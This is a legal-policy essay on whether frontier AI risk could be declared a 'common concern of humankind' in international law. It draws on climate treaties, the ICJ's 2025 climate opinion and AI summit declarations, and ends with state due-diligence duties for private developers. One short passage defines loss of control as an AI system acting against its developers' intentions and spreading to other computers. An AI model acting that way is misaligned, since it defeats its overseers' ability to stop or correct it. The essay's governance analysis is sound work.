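# Framing Frontier AI Risk as a Common Concern of Humankind

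## The legal phrase and the risk it would be applied to

In international law, a "common concern of humankind" is a problem that every state has a recognised interest in handling, even where the causes lie inside one state's borders. States have used the phrase since 1988, mostly for environmental problems. The best-known cases are climate change and biodiversity loss. The phrase does not turn any territory or resource into common property. Lawyers still disagree about how much legal effect it has.

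States could describe the risks of the most capable AI systems in the same way. Companies develop these systems within national borders and under national law, but people in any country could suffer if something goes badly wrong. The effect of the description would depend partly on the kind of legal text states put it in.

### Treaty, custom, soft law and advisory opinion

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it. Most treaties open with a preamble stating the parties' reasons and aims. Lawyers use the preamble to interpret the articles that follow, which normally contain the duties.

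Treaties are slow, and Kirgis (1990), in *Standing to Challenge Human Endeavors That Could Change the Climate*, thought this did the most damage where technology moves fast. Kirgis's example was the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed that industrialised countries would halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases that destroy ozone, by mid-1999. The protocol entered into force in January 1989. By May of that year, 81 nations had declared that they meant to phase out the gases completely by 2000, because the scientific findings had become so much worse.

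Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. These rules ordinarily bind a state even if it has not joined a treaty. One such rule obliges a state not to let activities under its control cause significant harm to other states. Because custom has no agreed text, states argue about what a rule requires in a new situation.

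Soft law consists of declarations and resolutions in which states set out what they expect of one another without binding themselves. Resolutions of the UN General Assembly are the usual example. Soft law can become binding if states copy its wording into a treaty. It can also become binding as customary law if states follow it consistently and believe they are legally obliged to do so.

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from an international body. The General Assembly may put "any legal question" to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court (provisions quoted by the court in UN General Assembly, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The answer does not bind states, but it carries great authority on what the law already is. The 2025 opinion concerned climate change, and Uhm interprets it as giving the phrase "common concern"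 a legal force it had lacked (*The ICJ Gives 'Common Concern' Principle Legal Teeth*, 2025).

### From Malta's proposal to the Paris Agreement

The phrase came from a Maltese initiative that first used different wording. In September 1988 Malta asked the General Assembly to take up an item entitled "Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind". Attard (1989), who advised on the legal side of the Maltese campaign, reports in *Protection of Global Climate* that about seventy states then called for measures to protect the climate.

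Kirgis presumes that negotiators replaced "heritage" with "concern" to stay out of a charged political argument over what common heritage implied for the deep seabed and outer space. That is plausible, though the change came early. Malta's first draft resolution, dated 26 October, was headed *Conservation of climate as part of the common heritage of mankind* (1988) but already used "common concern" in its first operative paragraph. By 18 November, Malta had changed the heading to *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind*. "Heritage" remained only in the name of the agenda item and in a line welcoming Malta's initiative.

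The UN General Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 6 December 1988, as resolution 43/53. Attard lists nineteen states that co-sponsored it with Malta, including Britain, Canada and India but not the United States, the Soviet Union or China.

The UN General Assembly recognised in the first paragraph that "climate change is a common concern of mankind", because climate is an essential condition of life on earth. Most of the remaining text sets out a programme of work. The Assembly endorsed the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked for a review of the science, the likely social and economic effects, the possible responses and the elements of a future convention.

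Governments adopted that convention within four years. The first line of the preamble to the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992) applies the phrase, with "humankind" in place of "mankind", to "change in the Earth's climate and its adverse effects". The preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity, also of 1992, applies it to "the conservation of biological diversity". The eleventh preambular paragraph of the Paris Agreement (2015) uses it again.

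Sánchez Castillo (2020), in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*, counts five treaties that use the phrase. The two less familiar ones concern crop genetic resources (2001) and intangible cultural heritage (2003), meaning the practices, knowledge and skills that communities regard as part of their culture. The 2003 treaty shows that states have used the phrase outside environmental law at least once, which helps answer the obvious objection to applying it to AI, that common concern belongs to that field. It is still a weak precedent, because traditional crafts are not hazardous.

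### A problem rather than a possession

The climate convention's wording is quite exact. The parties did not call the atmosphere a common concern, or the climate, but change in the climate and the harm that follows from it. In the biodiversity convention the concern is a task, conservation, and not the plants and animals themselves. (Crop genetic resources fit the pattern less neatly: on Sánchez Castillo's reading, the resources are themselves the concern.)

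The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that sets down and develops international law, made the same distinction in its guidelines on air pollution and climate. The preamble to *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) describes the atmosphere as "a natural resource" and its pollution and degradation as the common concern.

Common heritage, by contrast, is a status for places and resources, above all the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which no state may claim and whose benefits states are supposed to share through an international authority. Common concern does not make anything shared property, and it can apply to things that happen entirely on one state's territory.

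Ownership and sovereignty therefore remain unchanged, and the drafters took care to say so. Immediately after the line on common concern, the parties to the biodiversity convention reaffirmed that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. The parties to the climate convention restated the sovereign right of states to exploit their own resources and, in the same sentence, their responsibility not to damage the environment of others. Malta also treated the two as compatible. According to Attard, the elements it proposed for a climate convention placed the common concern directly beside the sovereign right of states to "exploit and utilize their climate".

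It is harder to say what the phrase does take away from a state. Sánchez Castillo surveys several scholars, among them Shelton, who holds that a matter of common concern no longer falls under a state's exclusive jurisdiction, and Bowman, who holds that it superimposes the international community's shared interests on state sovereignty. On either view, a state keeps its powers but can no longer answer criticism by saying that the matter is nobody else's business.

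For AI, the common concern would be the risk of severe harm. Models, chips and data centres would still belong to their current owners, under the laws of the state where they are located.

### What frontier AI risk means

Frontier AI risk is the danger of severe harm across borders from the most capable AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

Misuse, in which a person uses the system to harm a victim, is the most familiar of these. For instance, a criminal might use an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to break into a hospital's computers. The attacker could be in one country, use a model from a second and strike a hospital in a third.

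In an accident, a system fails without anyone attacking it and harms the people who relied on it. Companies offer the same model in many countries at once, so a fault in it can appear in all of them. The damage would grow with the importance of the work that people hand over to the model.

Loss of control means a system acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to stop it in time. An agent that can reach one outside computer over the internet may be able to reach others, and national borders do little to prevent this.

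The severe harm in the definition is still a forecast, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether that is enough. It was enough for the drafters of resolution 43/53 in 1988, who relied on "emerging evidence" that rising concentrations of greenhouse gases could cause warming. Between the October and November drafts they softened "severe" consequences to "potentially severe", but they kept the phrase "common concern". However, scientists could measure the rise in greenhouse gases, while AI researchers have no agreed measure of danger.

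The sources of the risk are also unusually concentrated. Private companies develop most of the leading systems, and most of those companies are in the United States and China. These two countries are the chief AI-leading states, meaning states in which companies develop the most capable models. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest public models, while Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run. International law places duties mainly on states, so any duty about frontier AI would normally reach a company through the state that regulates it.

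### Require, permit, encourage

People who argue about common concern often misunderstand each other because they have different degrees of legal force in mind. A rule may *require* something, so a state that doesn't do it breaks the law. It may *permit* something, so a state can do it without wronging another state that objects. Or it may only *encourage* something, so a state that doesn't do it invites criticism but doesn't break the law.

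The verbs usually show how strong a commitment is. In its guideline on cooperation, the International Law Commission wrote that states "have the obligation to cooperate" to protect the atmosphere. In the next paragraph, they "should" cooperate in improving scientific knowledge, and this "could" include exchanging information and monitoring jointly. The guideline does not require states to share their data, though someone who read only the first verb would think it did.

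Resolution 43/53 was softened in a similar way. The wording in Malta's October draft, "urgent action must be taken" on climate change, became "necessary and timely action should be taken" in the text the Assembly adopted. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Assembly uses the verbs "urges", "encourages" and "calls upon". The Paris Agreement also uses "should" where it acknowledges that climate change is a common concern of humankind. It says that parties "should" respect and consider their human rights obligations when they act on climate, though other law already binds states to those obligations.

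The wording mostly encourages states to act, and the main dispute is over what it permits them to do. Kirgis called the 1988 resolution as a whole "ultrasoft law" and accepted that its key paragraph prescribes no conduct, but saw the paragraph's function as making international regulation of the climate legitimate. Kirgis then went further and inferred that states owe any duties they have about the climate to all other states, so any state may complain of a breach without showing that it has suffered special harm. Applied to AI, that would let a country with no AI industry object to how an AI-leading state supervises its companies, provided that the AI-leading state had a duty to supervise them.

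The International Law Commission has been much more cautious. In 2015 it removed the phrase from its draft guidelines because the legal consequences were unclear, and instead called atmospheric damage a "pressing concern of the international community as a whole". It restored the phrase in the 2021 text, but explained in the commentary that the expression identifies a problem requiring cooperation from the entire international community and creates no rights or obligations as such. The Commission also ruled out, for the purposes of the guidelines, the duties owed to all states that Kirgis had inferred.

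Other lawyers would give the phrase more legal force. *The Emerging Principle of Common Concern*, a paper on the World Trade Institute's website, sets out a principle that would authorize states, and in part oblige them, to act beyond their own borders within existing agreements. The paper argues for what the law should become, and it predicts resistance and perhaps retaliation when large powers act on the principle. Brunnée (2007), in *Common Areas, Common Heritage, and Common Concern*, sees such concepts as having influence mainly in treaty regimes, where states can adjust their commitments over time, and less in customary law.

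A state may have duties concerning AI even without the phrase, because the customary duty to prevent harm to other states would still apply. Duties that already exist are not a reason to adopt the common concern framing. The question is what the law would require of states if they declared frontier AI risk a common concern of humankind, what it would permit them to do about AI development in other countries, what it would only encourage, and how much of this is already true without any declaration.

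## Whether frontier AI risk has been declared a common concern, and what a declaration would change

The best evidence of what the "common concern" label adds is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. States and international organisations made more than 250 submissions, a record for the Court, and every judge voted for the result. Courtoy notes in *Halftone Climate Justice in The Hague* that only four earlier advisory opinions had been unanimous, although twelve separate opinions show that some of the judges had reservations about this one.

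### How the Court used the phrase

Uhm counts 11 uses of "common concern" in the opinion. The phrase first appears in the legal reasoning in paragraph 95, where the Court was deciding how much conduct to examine. It chose a wide scope, covering any act or omission by states, or by private actors within their jurisdiction, that harms the climate system through greenhouse gas emissions. It did so mainly because the General Assembly had worded its question broadly. It added that a wide scope was "particularly apt" for a problem of this magnitude, which the Assembly had called the "common concern of mankind".

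In paragraph 115, the Court wrote that UN member states must follow the principles of the UN Charter, "including when addressing problems of common concern, such as climate change". States must follow those principles whatever problem they are addressing, so describing climate change as a common concern does not change that duty. The words "such as" do imply that other problems could also be of common concern.

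The most quoted passage is paragraph 308, which closes the Court's discussion of the duty to cooperate. The Court wrote that "Climate change is a common concern" and, in a separate sentence, that cooperation is not a "matter of choice" but "a pressing need and a legal obligation". It did not explain whether the obligation follows from the common concern or is a separate point.

In Uhm's reading, the Court affirmed common concern as a legal principle and tied it directly to the customary duty to cooperate. Uhm also reads paragraph 95 as linking the principle to states' responsibility for companies.

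The order of the Court's argument makes this hard to accept. The judges established the duty to cooperate in paragraphs 140 to 142, before they reached paragraph 308. They based it on the UN Charter, a 1970 General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states, many environmental treaties and declarations, and state practice, without mentioning common concern. Courtoy likewise traces the duty to cooperate to the duty to prevent environmental harm. Paragraph 95 settles what the Court would look at. The Court derives the obligation to regulate companies later in the opinion, from the customary duty to prevent harm.

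The phrase did play some part in the Court's reasoning. In paragraph 285 the Court wrote that states need to share technical knowledge about climate change, and gave as one reason "its status as an issue of common concern". It also cited the phrase's use in the treaty preambles among its reasons for holding that each party owes its climate treaty duties to all the other parties. However, it based the matching conclusion about customary duties on every state's interest in shared environments such as the atmosphere.

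Jahn and Suchantke, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, take a middle position that fits these passages better. They describe common concern as a principle of interpretation that the Court used to support duties of cooperation and prevention, which have their own legal basis. Without it, those duties would still exist, but the Court would have one less reason to read them broadly.

Other courts and governments have used common concern in much the same way. Ahmad and Bogdanova (2025) report in *Sovereignty Strikes Back* that Switzerland relied on it in its statement to the Court to argue for a wider duty to prevent harm. They also report that the European Court of Human Rights drew on the phrase in 2024, in a climate policy case brought by an association of older Swiss women. The phrase helped that court to connect climate change with human rights and to let associations sue on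 behalf of future generations.

In paragraph 126, the International Court of Justice called the protection of the ozone layer "an issue of common concern". States wrote the ozone convention in 1985, three years before Malta's resolution, and it does not contain the phrase. So a court could presumably describe AI risk in the same words before states declare anything. That is convenient for advocates, but the Court's use of the phrase here also suggests that the judges did not think it mattered very much.

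The choice between these readings matters a great deal for AI. If Uhm is right, a General Assembly vote calling AI risk a common concern might create a legal duty to cooperate. If the duty came from custom, the vote would do much less, because the Court found a duty to cooperate "for the protection of the environment", which took decades of environmental practice to establish. States have no comparable record of practice on AI. Ahmad and Bogdanova, who want the phrase to have strong effects, acknowledge that duties to cooperate are uncommon in international law and exist only where states have consented to them or custom has formed. A declaration would give lawyers a reason to read states' existing duties broadly, but those duties are more limited for AI than for climate.

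### Cottier's stronger theory

Thomas Cottier, a trade lawyer at the World Trade Institute, thinks the label should itself create duties. He led a four-year research project on the question from 2015, in which Ahmad and Bogdanova wrote their doctoral theses.

The theory starts with a threshold because the label creates duties. The problem must be real, cross borders, and be one that states can solve or prevent only by acting together. To count as a common concern of *humankind*, it must also be likely to damage global peace, stability and welfare. Frontier AI risk plausibly meets this threshold, though much depends on how likely the harm must be. An AI-assisted attack on several countries' power grids would meet any version of the test, but a state that doubts forecasts of such an attack could argue that the threshold requires more than a possibility.

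Recognition would bring three kinds of obligation. First, states would have to cooperate, which for Cottier means consulting openly and in good faith, setting up institutions, and carrying out what they agree within a reasonable time. Second, they would have to take adequate measures at home, within their means, whether or not a treaty requires it. Cottier calls this "homework", and for a state leading in AI it would mean regulating its developers. Third, states would be responsible for securing compliance by others. If a state neither cooperated nor dealt with the problem at home, other states could take measures against it, provided they gave notice first and the measures were necessary, proportionate and open to review by a court.

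This last part goes well beyond present law. A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. The victim of a breach can take countermeasures, but lawyers dispute whether third states can. Under Cottier's theory, third states would in some cases be expected to. Trade restrictions are the obvious tool, and Ahmad and Bogdanova themselves warn that governments could use a common concern as an excuse for protectionism.

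In *The Principle of Common Concern of Humankind*, Cottier and Ahmad (2021), who support the theory, call it a "future principle" that could emerge as states make claims and other states respond to them. Ahmad and Bogdanova, also supporters, say that no international legal instrument has yet formally endorsed the idea that recognising a common concern creates a duty to cooperate.

States have also passed up chances to give the phrase "common concern" more force. Shinya Murase, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the atmosphere, wanted a separate guideline on it. When the Commission replaced the phrase with the weaker "pressing concern" in 2015, most of the states that commented, including China, France and Japan, supported the change. Germany, Portugal and Micronesia were among the few that preferred "common concern". In the negotiations that led to the high seas biodiversity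 treaty of 2023, the International Union for Conservation of Nature tried to have common concern included as a general principle, but the parties chose common heritage instead.

Opinion has shifted since the Paris Agreement, however. By 2020, Finland and Japan, which had both supported the weaker wording, were asking the Commission to restore the phrase. Speaking for the Nordic countries, Finland argued that if the problem was the phrase's unclear legal effect, the Commission could clarify it in its commentary. The Commission did this in 2021, stating that the phrase has no legal effect of its own.

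A more basic objection is that international law mostly binds states to what they have accepted, while the theory seems to impose duties on them because a problem is serious. Cottier replies that no state has to subscribe to the principle, and that sovereignty has always included responsibility for people's security and welfare, which governments can now protect only together. The point about sovereignty is a good argument for cooperating. But making the principle optional concedes most of what an advocate would want in the case of AI, because a government that did not want the duties could decline to subscribe.

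Enforcement raises a similar difficulty. Ahmad and Bogdanova observe that the economies large enough to punish others for not sharing low-carbon technology are also its main source. The same is true of AI. The United States and China are the two states best able to put pressure on an AI-leading state, and smaller countries that tried would risk their access to the models, chips and cloud services they depend on.

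The label's breadth is also a problem. The project's researchers applied the theory to monetary stability, economic inequality, migration, human rights sanctions and ocean plastic. A case can be made for each, but the more problems the label covers, the more reluctant governments will be to attach strict duties to it.

### What states have said about AI

States do not appear to have called frontier AI risk a common concern of humankind in any widely supported text, though they have come close several times.

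The nearest wording is in the Bletchley Declaration, which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They wrote that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", called many AI risks "inherently international in nature", and said they would work on "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern". The last phrase resembles "common concern of humankind", the wording used for climate change, but it refers to a concern shared by the governments at the summit, and they agreed only to find out which risks fit that description.

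In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, which the United States had proposed. In it, states recognised that the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI poses risks, but they focused largely on risks to development and human rights, and they left out military AI. China proposed resolution 78/311 of July 2024, which is about helping developing countries build AI capacity. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, states undertook to improve the governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity" and agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue.

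All three texts treat AI mainly as a source of benefits that too few countries enjoy. That is a reasonable focus for the General Assembly, but it is closer to benefit-sharing under common heritage than to a common concern about harm.

Only one of the texts is a treaty. The Council of Europe opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, to countries outside Europe as well as its own members. Parties must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they must cooperate to achieve the convention's purpose. However, a party does not have to apply these obligations to activities that protect its national security, and the treaty was not written to address a loss of control over a frontier model.

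Scientists have gone further than governments. In a 2023 joint statement, a group of Chinese and Western researchers called AI safety "a global public good" and said that governments, especially those of leading AI nations, have a responsibility to prevent the worst outcomes. In economics, a public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. This is why states will invest too little in safety if each acts alone. The term has no settled legal effect, and a statement by scientists is not state practice.

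The language became stronger in late 2026. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers that the world was close to "irreversible change" that would affect "generations of humanity to come", according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). That month, several leaders called for pacing and coordination in their UN speeches. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions.

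The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), opens with the signatories' "shared interest and common responsibility". They describe the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. An advocate could fairly say that the text expresses the whole idea of a common concern without using the term.

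The signatories' shared interest has a different object, though, which is "building advanced artificial intelligence that is safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". That is a joint commitment to making a product well, and it's not surprising that companies could sign it. The text does not mention other states having a recognised interest in how a government supervises its developers, which "common concern" would add.

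Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the summit's Call to Action asked mainly for investment in AI capacity in the global South. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify the risks, and that accountability must reach the companies, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

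A Secretary-General can propose a declaration but cannot make one on behalf of states. Guterres also has little time left to press for one, because his term ends in December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

### Who has stayed outside

The most important absentee is the United States. In 2024 it proposed resolution 78/265 and signed the Council of Europe convention, but its policy changed with the new administration in January 2025. At the AI summit in Paris that February, it declined to sign the final statement, and Vice President J. D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain did not sign either, saying the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States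 rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The two American objections are about the cost of regulation and who should do the regulating. Both are compatible with accepting that the risks cross borders. A declaration that gave no power to any international body would avoid the second objection. If it also contained no regulatory duties, it would largely avoid the first, but it would be weak.

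The US government is also unlikely to sign a treaty that obliges it to license AI developers, because it has chosen not to license them at home. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary and notes that the order pointedly rejects mandatory licensing. In September, Trump and several chief executives reached an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

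China's position is harder to determine. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its representative at the summit called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable" (quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a UN-centred AI safety system and speaks of a "shared future for humankind", a standard expression in Chinese diplomacy. On this evidence, China would probably be more comfortable than the United States with a General Assembly text. But it was also one of the states that preferred to keep "common concern" out of the guidelines on the atmosphere.

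Neither country signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that did, and reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the text has no effective means of enforcement. It is rather odd that some leading American developers have accepted a common responsibility that their own government has not.

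These absences matter legally as well as politically. Since 1969, the International Court of Justice has looked for widespread practice before recognizing a customary rule, including practice by the states whose interests the rule especially affects. For frontier AI, these are surely the states that lead in developing it. A state that persistently objects while a rule is forming is also generally not bound by it. Even if a hundred small countries voted for a declaration, it would be difficult to build custom on it against the steady opposition of the United States.

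### What to declare, and where

A declaration would have to specify what the common concern is. States could name *AI* itself, which would be simple and popular because it would cover jobs, access to computing power, disinformation and governments' other worries about AI. But it would also suggest that every country has a recognised interest in other countries' technology industries. The drafters of the climate and biodiversity conventions avoided the equivalent mistake by naming a harm (climate change and its adverse effects) in one and a task (conserving biological diversity) in the other.

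If *AI safety* were the common concern, the concern would be a task, like the conservation of biological diversity. States could cooperate on it without accusing each other, and it suits the scientists' idea of a public good. But people use "safety" for anything from the advice chatbots give teenagers to the loss of control over a frontier model. A state could point to its work on chatbot advice and say that it was addressing the common concern.

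*Catastrophic AI risk* comes closest to the climate wording, because it names the harm. It also fits Cottier's threshold best and leaves the most room for national policy on everything else. But governments would argue about which systems and dangers qualify, and many developing countries would ask why they should put diplomatic effort into a text that offers them nothing on access. The Barbados summit shows how strongly they feel about access.

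A declaration limited to catastrophic AI risk could also cover related issues. Ahmad and Bogdanova argue that once states recognise a problem as a common concern, issues connected with it are also common concerns to the extent of that connection. Their example is the transfer of low-carbon technology, which counts insofar as a lack of it holds up climate action. By the same logic, the declaration would cover the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) where a thief could use them to cause a catastrophe, but not the theft of ordinary trade secrets.

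The choice of instrument determines a declaration's initial legal force. A General Assembly resolution is the quickest option. In 1988, Malta went from request to adopted text in about three months, and no great power has a veto in the Assembly. Wording in a preamble requires a treaty, and a binding article also requires states willing to accept a duty. For the United States, a new binding duty would probably also require the consent of two thirds of the Senate. This consideration shaped the Paris Agreement. In the last hours of negotiations in 2015, the American delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence on developed countries' emission targets.

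An advisory opinion cannot make frontier AI risk a common concern of humankind, because the International Court of Justice "states the existing law and does not legislate", as it repeated in the climate case.

Later decisions can create obligations based on the wording of a treaty's preamble. In 2021 the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted rules for countries that cooperate in cutting emissions, for example by trading reductions. These rules require each participating country to report how its cooperation reflects the preamble's paragraph on common concern. The reporting duty comes from the 2021 decision, but the preamble supplied the wording it refers to.

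### Three sample sentences

The differences are easiest to see in actual drafts. All three below use the narrow object. The first would go into a General Assembly resolution:

> The General Assembly *recognises* that the risk of severe cross-border harm from the most capable AI systems is a common concern of humankind, and *urges* states where companies develop such systems to warn other states of serious incidents.

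A declaration would not require states to do anything, but it would encourage AI-leading states to warn others. It would permit very little that is new, since states may already raise each other's AI policies at the UN. But a government that had voted for the text could no longer convincingly claim that a dangerous model was a purely internal affair. If governments then began to warn each other regularly, the practice could in time become customary international law.

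The second sentence would stand in the preamble to a treaty:

> The Parties, *acknowledging* that the risk of severe cross-border harm from the most capable AI systems is a common concern of humankind, and *reaffirming* the sovereign right of each state to regulate AI within its jurisdiction, have agreed as follows.

This preamble also requires nothing on its own, and its effect depends on the treaty's articles. Suppose one article required each party to take "appropriate measures" to supervise developers. A party might argue that measures to protect its own population were enough. The other parties could answer that the treaty's stated purpose was to deal with harm across borders, so measures that ignored foreigners could not be appropriate. The preamble would then increase what the article required. The words on sovereignty support the narrower reading, and the state under criticism would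 certainly quote them. They would probably be needed to get that state to sign, as they were in 1992.

The third sentence is a binding article:

> Each Party *shall* take all reasonable measures to prevent the most capable AI systems that companies develop within its jurisdiction from causing severe harm in other states, and *shall* notify the other Parties without delay of any incident that creates a risk of such harm.

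The law here requires both supervision and warning. A party that made no serious effort to supervise its developers would be in breach even if nothing had gone wrong, and the other parties could demand that it comply. An accident alone would not put a party in breach if it had made every reasonable effort to supervise them. The drafters would have to define "the most capable AI systems", preferably in an annex that the parties could update, because any fixed measure of capability would be out of date within a year or two.

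The phrase "common concern of humankind" is not in the third draft, and adding it would hardly change what a party must do, because the duty comes from the word "shall" and the state's consent. A campaigner who could get the article should not give it up for the phrase. But if states would not agree to the article as things stand, the first sentence could still help start the negotiation, as resolution 43/53 did for climate.

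### Proposals for a framework convention

Several authors have proposed combining the second and third forms in a framework convention, a treaty in which states first agree on principles, institutions and a way of making decisions. They then add detailed duties in later agreements called protocols, which each state can join separately. The climate and ozone regimes both began this way.

The most specific proposal is the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The convention would set out how states choose the most urgent matters for joint action. One protocol would cover global risks to public safety and security, and might sort AI into tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international rules. States would coordinate their regulation of higher-risk systems and license them under common safety standards.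 They would allow very high-risk AI to be developed only under special restrictions. The phrase "common concern" would fit naturally in the convention's preamble, while the protocol would contain the duties.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, also examine the prospects for a framework convention, with general-purpose models, AI agents and other frontier systems in mind. People could misuse these systems, and the systems may develop hazardous capabilities that nobody planned. A framework convention appeals partly because negotiators can agree now on who will write the detailed rules and how, even though they cannot yet write them for capabilities that have not appeared.

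The most serious objection is that this process may take too long. The climate convention was adopted in 1992 and its first protocol with binding emission targets in 1997. That protocol entered into force only in 2005, more than sixteen years after the General Assembly had declared climate change a common concern. The ozone regime was much faster, with a convention in 1985 and a protocol in force by the start of 1989, so a convention followed by a protocol does not have to be slow. But even four years is a long time in AI, where the strongest models of late 2022 are now mainly of historical interest.

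A second difficulty is that governments could easily sign the convention's principles and then decline to join its protocols, leaving the convention with little substance. The American order of June 2026, for example, rules out domestically the kind of licensing tier that the Canadian proposal includes. Supporters can answer that a convention gives its parties regular meetings and a secretariat, which keep governments working on the subject until politics changes. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much time one thinks is left to act.

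Others doubt that a single treaty is the right aim. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) instead expects many overlapping institutions. Some would include all states and others only a few like-minded ones, some would include companies and civil society, and only part of what they agreed would be binding. This fairly describes what has happened since, from Bletchley to the Paris Call. Such arrangements are quicker to set up and can proceed without reluctant governments. They also let each government choose the least demanding forum. A declaration of common concern that covered all states would partly protect against this.

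Another argument is that existing international law already gives advocates what they are asking for. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* contends that the precautionary principle obliges states to regulate catastrophic AI risk. The principle is that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. The paper compares AI experts' current warnings with earlier warnings about environmental damage that science could not yet fully explain. The comparison is a good one, but states accepted the principle for environmental damage, and no international court has yet endorsed extending it to AI.

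A convention would bind only the states that joined it. If the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, stayed out, only existing customary international law would bind them. The members could still agree on definitions and a common form for reporting incidents, which would be useful to have ready.

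## What states would owe for the conduct of private AI developers

If the United States and China never join an AI treaty, the most useful rule that still binds them is the customary duty to prevent harm to other states. Courts developed much of this duty in disputes over industrial plants, such as smelters and pulp mills, that were often privately owned. It therefore already deals with the situation that matters for AI, in which a company's dangerous activity in one country harms people in another.

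A state would owe due diligence, which means making the efforts that others can reasonably expect of it, but not guaranteeing the result. Applying this duty to AI is harder to support because judges have mostly applied it to environmental damage, and most of the harm people fear from AI is not environmental.

### A company's act and a state's failure

A state is responsible for what its own organs do, such as its ministries, army and courts, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its control. It is not responsible for what other people do merely because they live or do business on its territory. If a criminal used an American company's model to shut down a hospital in Kenya, neither the criminal's attack nor the company's carelessness would count as an act of the United States.

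The United States might still have broken the law by failing to supervise the company. In the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), some governments argued that they could not be held responsible for the emissions of private firms. The judges replied that the question of attributing a company's conduct to the state does not arise (paragraph 428). Due diligence requires states to regulate private actors, so the wrongful act is the state's own failure to do so. Under paragraph 282, a state's rules must cover "public and private operators" and come with effective monitoring and enforcement.

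The Court also said that government actions, such as licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels, can form part of a breach (paragraph 427). By analogy, a government that paid for a developer's data centre while ignoring signs that the developer's models were dangerous would presumably be in a worse position than one that had done nothing.

Both kinds of responsibility arose in one of the precedents the Court cited, its 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran. The militants who seized the embassy in 1979 were not acting for Iran, but Iran broke the law by failing to protect the building. Once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and kept it going, the militants' acts became acts of the state. An AI developer's conduct could likewise become an act of the state if a government began to direct it.

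A state that supervised its developers properly would owe nothing under this duty for an accident that happened anyway. In the climate case, the Court also declined to treat the "polluter pays" principle as part of the law between states.

### From Trail Smelter to the climate opinions

The duty goes back to a privately owned smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes injury by fumes in another. The word "permit" brought the private company's conduct under the rule. But the tribunal limited the rule to cases "of serious consequence" and required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. A state worried about AI could rarely produce such evidence before a disaster.

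The Corfu Channel case (1949) arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines. It held that Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and that it should have warned approaching ships. The Court said a state must not knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States". This is the broadest version of the rule, since it is not limited to pollution, and the most promising for AI.

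Later cases made the duty more demanding but tied it to the environment. In Pulp Mills (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a mill on their shared river, the Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. The state must also adopt rules and enforce them with some vigilance.

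A company may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a sponsoring state fails to meet its due diligence obligation if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Under this standard, a state must act on much weaker evidence than was required in 1941. The precedent fits AI imperfectly because a sponsoring state has vouched for its contractor, while governments generally have not vouched for AI developers.

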